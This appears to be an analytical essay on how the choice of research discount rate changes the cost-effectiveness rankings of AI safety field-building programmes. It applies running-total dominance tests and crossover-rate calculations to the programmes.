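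For more complicated profiles, an analyst can subtract one programme's yearly benefits per dollar from the other's and look for the discount rate at which the difference has a present value of zero. The finance textbook page *2.3 Solution to Problem NPV vs. IRR* uses this method to find the crossover rate for two investments. Foster and Mitra (2003) recount in *Ranking Investment Projects* that the economist Irving Fisher described the same rate in 1930 and called it the "rate of return over cost".

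The ranking of two programmes can also change more than once as the rate rises. Suppose one provides one research year now and five more ten years from now, while the other provides five research years five years from now. The first ranks higher at rates below 6.3% and above 22.7%, and the second ranks higher in between. An analyst who tried only 4% and 30% would conclude that the rate made no difference.

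### A test that needs no rate

Sometimes one programme comes first at every positive rate, even though the two programmes' benefits are spread differently over time. This is guaranteed if its running total of benefits per dollar, counted from the start, is never below the other's and is above it at some date. Such a programme also does at least as well as the other at a rate of zero.

The reason is that a discounted total can be rewritten in terms of running totals. If B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ are the running totals and w₀, w₁, …, wₙ are the time weights, the discounted value is

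B₀(w₀ − w₁) + B₁(w₁ − w₂) + … + Bₙwₙ

With a positive rate, the weights fall over time, so every difference in brackets is positive. A programme with larger running totals therefore has a larger discounted value.

One of Foster and Mitra's examples has these yearly returns, with costs as negative numbers:

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | −2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
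| Project B | −6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Running total for A | −2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Running total for B | −6 | −3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Project B returns more than Project A in three of the five periods, but its running total never exceeds Project A's. Project A therefore ranks first at any positive discount rate.

A project can fail this test and still rank first at every constant positive rate. Suppose project C returns 2 more than project D now, 5 less after one year and 5 more after two. C's running total is behind D's after the first year, but its discounted value is higher at every such rate. This exception disappears if the rate can vary over time. With weights of 0.9 after one year and 0.1 after two, C is worth 2 less than D. A funder might use such weights if they expected advanced AI to arrive during the second year.

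Foster and Mitra prove that when discount rates are positive and can vary freely from year to year, the running-total test identifies exactly the cases in which one project always ranks first. The test therefore suits research well, since a field's growth may slow and the arrival hazard may rise and then fall. But it doesn't cover negative rates, which make later benefits count for more than earlier ones. If negative rates are allowed and the weights can follow any pattern, a project is certain to rank first only if it is at least as good as the other in every year.

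The test can be too strict. A programme with a hundred times the benefits of another would fail if it started a month later, because someone might think research will stop mattering within that month. In *Spaces for agreement*, Dietz and Matei (2015) deal with such cases by excluding extreme preferences. They also extend the test to uncertain benefits and apply their method to climate policy, where people have long disagreed about discount rates. No policy passed the strict test, but after excluding extreme attitudes to time and risk, they found that nearly everyone would prefer large cuts in emissions.

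### The Center's professional programmes

The Center's three programmes for working researchers never change order in its sensitivity analysis. They all aim to affect research that starts immediately, so their time profiles are almost the same. The last modelling stage, which adds discounting, productivity and departures from AI, reduced the estimates of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per dollar 14-fold for both the NeurIPS workshop and the Trojan Detection Challenge. The workshop's estimate was 8.5 times the challenge's both before and after that stage.

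The NeurIPS social comes first at any plausible rate. But the event cost only $5,200, and the Center expects socials to scale up less well than workshops or prizes, so the ranking does not mean a funder should spend everything on socials.

### The Center's student programmes

Student programmes mostly keep their order too. Undergraduate stipends score about 18 times as much per dollar as the summer course MLSS, both before and after the last stage. The Atlas Fellowship falls further behind at high rates because its participants are still in high school.

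The student group is the exception. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, it ranks first among the four programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. It does well at very high rates because some of its members are already PhD students who will do research soon, and research done later counts for little at those rates.

"Very low" must mean below zero here. Before the last stage, with no discounting, the group scored 2,800 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 1,000 for MLSS and 340 for Atlas. For the group to come last at a rate of zero, productivity and attrition would have to reduce its score several times more than they reduce the other programmes' scores. At a negative rate, the last years of a career count most, which favours younger participants because they will still be working when today's PhD students have retired.

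### Students against professionals

The rate matters more when programmes for students are compared with programmes for professionals. Before the last stage, undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge scored 5,500. After it, the stipends scored 340 and the Challenge scored 390.

The Center plotted its programmes' cost-effectiveness at different rates and noted that their order "is not robust to changes in the research discount rate in general". Its post doesn't list the crossover rates, but a rough calculation can estimate them. The table below converts the published figures at 20% to other rates using the simplified careers from earlier, which assume a constant stream of research until year 60. Research starts now for professionals, in two years for the student group, in six for stipends and MLSS, and in eight for Atlas. The last row is the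 Center's benchmark of paying a talented scientist for one year.

| QARYs per $1 million | 0% | 4% | 10% | 20% (published) | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS workshop | 44,000 | 16,000 | 7,000 | 3,300 | 2,100 | 1,400 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 5,200 | 1,900 | 820 | 390 | 240 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 16,000 | 4,900 | 1,500 | 340 | 95 | 26 |
| Student group | 2,800 | 1,000 | 370 | 140 | 67 | 34 |
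| MLSS | 870 | 280 | 81 | 19 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 330 | 97 | 25 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| One year of a scientist's time | 190 | 180 | 180 | 170 | 160 | 150 |

The programmes' figures are too high at low discount rates because the simplified careers leave out how attrition builds up over decades. The rankings should be more reliable than the totals.

On these figures, stipends and the Trojan Detection Challenge are equally cost-effective at a discount rate of about 18%, two percentage points below the Center's default. The Challenge's narrow lead at 20% is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better programme. Stipends are well ahead at 10%, as the Challenge is at 30%.

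The Challenge has the higher running total of research at first, but the stipends catch up after about eight and a half years. Anyone who thinks safety research will stop mattering before then should prefer the Challenge at any non-negative discount rate.

The NeurIPS workshop scores higher than the stipends both before the last stage (47,000 to 18,000) and after it (3,300 to 340). In the simplified version, its running total is also higher at every date, so it ranks above the stipends at any non-negative discount rate, constant or not.

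The Center finds that stipends become the best-performing programme at very low rates. These rates must be negative, because the social scored 394,000 with no discounting, more than the stipends. Retirement could explain how the stipends catch up. If today's professionals stop working in thirty years and today's students in forty-five, the stipends would overtake the workshop at about −6% and the social at about −23%.

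Comparing the student programmes with the year of a scientist's time is more informative, because it tests whether field-building is better than paying for research directly.

| Student programme | Beats a year of a scientist's time below |
|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 26% |
| Student group | 18% |
| MLSS | 6% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 2% |

The Center considers both 20% and 30% plausible discount rates. Stipends are twice as cost-effective as funding the scientist at 20%, but clearly less cost-effective at 30%. The estimate for Atlas is the least certain because it is so low that modest attrition could make Atlas the less cost-effective option at every non-negative rate.

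These crossover rates also depend on the assumption that the scientist has ten times the average ability. If the scientist had average ability, the stipends would come first at any rate below about 45%.

### AI Safety Camp

Rankings can also be wrong when analysts compare estimates that use different discount rates. Holton's estimate for AI Safety Camp was 333 QARYs per $1 million. It fell to 75 with the Center's 20% rate and without the engineers, and to about 38 with a three-year delay.

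With a score of 333, the Camp looked about as good as undergraduate stipends and twice as good as funding a scientist. (The Center's estimate for MLSS was only 19, though Holton thought the two figures were similar.) With a score of 75, the Camp ranks below the student group. With a score of 38, it is about level with the Center's other benchmark, paying for a PhD student (35).

The corrected ranking still compares estimates that treat relevance differently. Holton counted every recruit's research as equally relevant, whereas the Center raised its estimate for stipends roughly sevenfold to account for ability and relevance, with nearly all of the increase coming from relevance. Without that increase, the stipends would score about 49, not far above the Camp.

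The cost of recruiting someone is also uncertain. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked at 101 participants from three online camps and judged that 8 had plausibly changed careers because of the Camp. They put the cost per new researcher at $6,000 to $60,000, allowing for a conversion rate of 5 to 10% and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000. This range alone would move the final estimate from 190 to 19, so the Camp could rank just above the benchmark scientist or level with MLSS.

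Holton and Yagudin also compare spending about $80,000 to fund an existing researcher for a year with spending about $40,000 to create a new one. If the new researcher starts in three years, has a long career and does equally good work, creating researchers comes first at any discount rate below about 41%, assuming somebody else pays the new researcher's salary. If the same funder pays it, at today's price, funding the existing researcher comes first at every non-negative rate, as long as some good researchers still lack funding.

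In a comment on the assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS says that MATS believes much of its impact comes from helping people who might have entered the field anyway to do so sooner, rather than from bringing in people who wouldn't have. A couple of extra years at the start of a career have a very different time profile from a whole career, even if the participants are the same age.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one programme converts 7.9% of its participants, as the Camp may have done, and another brings everyone's entry forward by two years at the same cost per person. With long careers, the two are equally good when

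1 − (1 − r)² = 0.079

which gives a crossover rate of 4%. If careers last forty years, it is 2.6%. At 20%, the programme that speeds people up is worth more than four times as much as the one that converts them. A funder's choice between these programmes could therefore depend on whether they discount research like GiveWell discounts income or like the Center discounts research.

### How much does the rate matter compared with relevance?

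*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates that a programme's impact could differ by three orders of magnitude between two plausible views about the relevance of research topics. On the figures above, changing the discount rate from 4% to 30% alters the ratio between stipends and the Trojan Detection Challenge about sixfold. The largest such change for any two of the Center's seven programmes is about twelvefold, between Atlas and the professional programmes.

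The relevance of a research topic can also cancel out when two programmes are compared. If both move people into research on trojans, a funder who thinks the topic is half as useful should halve both estimates, which leaves the ranking the same. The ranking can change when the programmes move people into different topics, or when one of them changes people's topics more than expected.

The Center's hypothetical prize for research on power aversion shows how large this effect can be. The modellers copied the Trojan Detection Challenge, cut the awards by $15,000 and replaced the topic with one they considered ten times as relevant. Cost-effectiveness rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, more than the NeurIPS workshop's. Because the two prizes have nearly the same timing, the new one keeps its 25-fold advantage at any discount rate.

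Uncertainty about relevance also makes the crossover rates uncertain. If stipends improved the relevance of students' research by twice as much as the Center assumes, they would rank above the Trojan Detection Challenge at any discount rate below 27%, instead of 18%. If they improved it by half as much, the crossover would be 8%. An error of this size is plausible, because the Center says its method for estimating relevance is not robust. Measuring what participants go on to study could settle the ranking for many funders, even if they disagree about the discount rate.

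### What should a modeller report?

Foster and Mitra recommend that any evaluation using a single discount rate also report the range of rates over which its conclusion holds. If one programme comes first at every rate, the comparison is settled. If it comes first only within a limited range, people can discuss whether that range includes every reasonable rate, which is easier than agreeing on one number.

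For a research programme, the starting point is the time profile, which is how much counterfactual research the programme adds in each future year, before discounting. Readers could then apply their own time weights, including ones that change from year to year, without rerunning the model. The profile should already include attrition and productivity. The Center's build-up tables introduce attrition and productivity in the same step as the discount rate, so readers can't remove only the discounting.

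A modeller should also report the undiscounted total and the date when counting stops. That date hardly matters at a 20% discount rate, matters a lot at 0%, and can matter more than anything else in the model at a negative rate.

A modeller should report the crossover rates with the main alternatives, and how much they move when the most uncertain inputs change. For example, undergraduate stipends beat a year of a talented scientist's time at discount rates below about 26%, and the Trojan Detection Challenge below about 18%. The second crossover could be anywhere from 8% to 27% if the relevance estimate is wrong by a factor of two. The textbook page *2.3 Solution to Problem NPV vs. IRR* advises analysts to be wary of choosing on present value alone when their rate is within about a percentage point of the crossover. The margin should be much wider for inputs as uncertain as the Center's.
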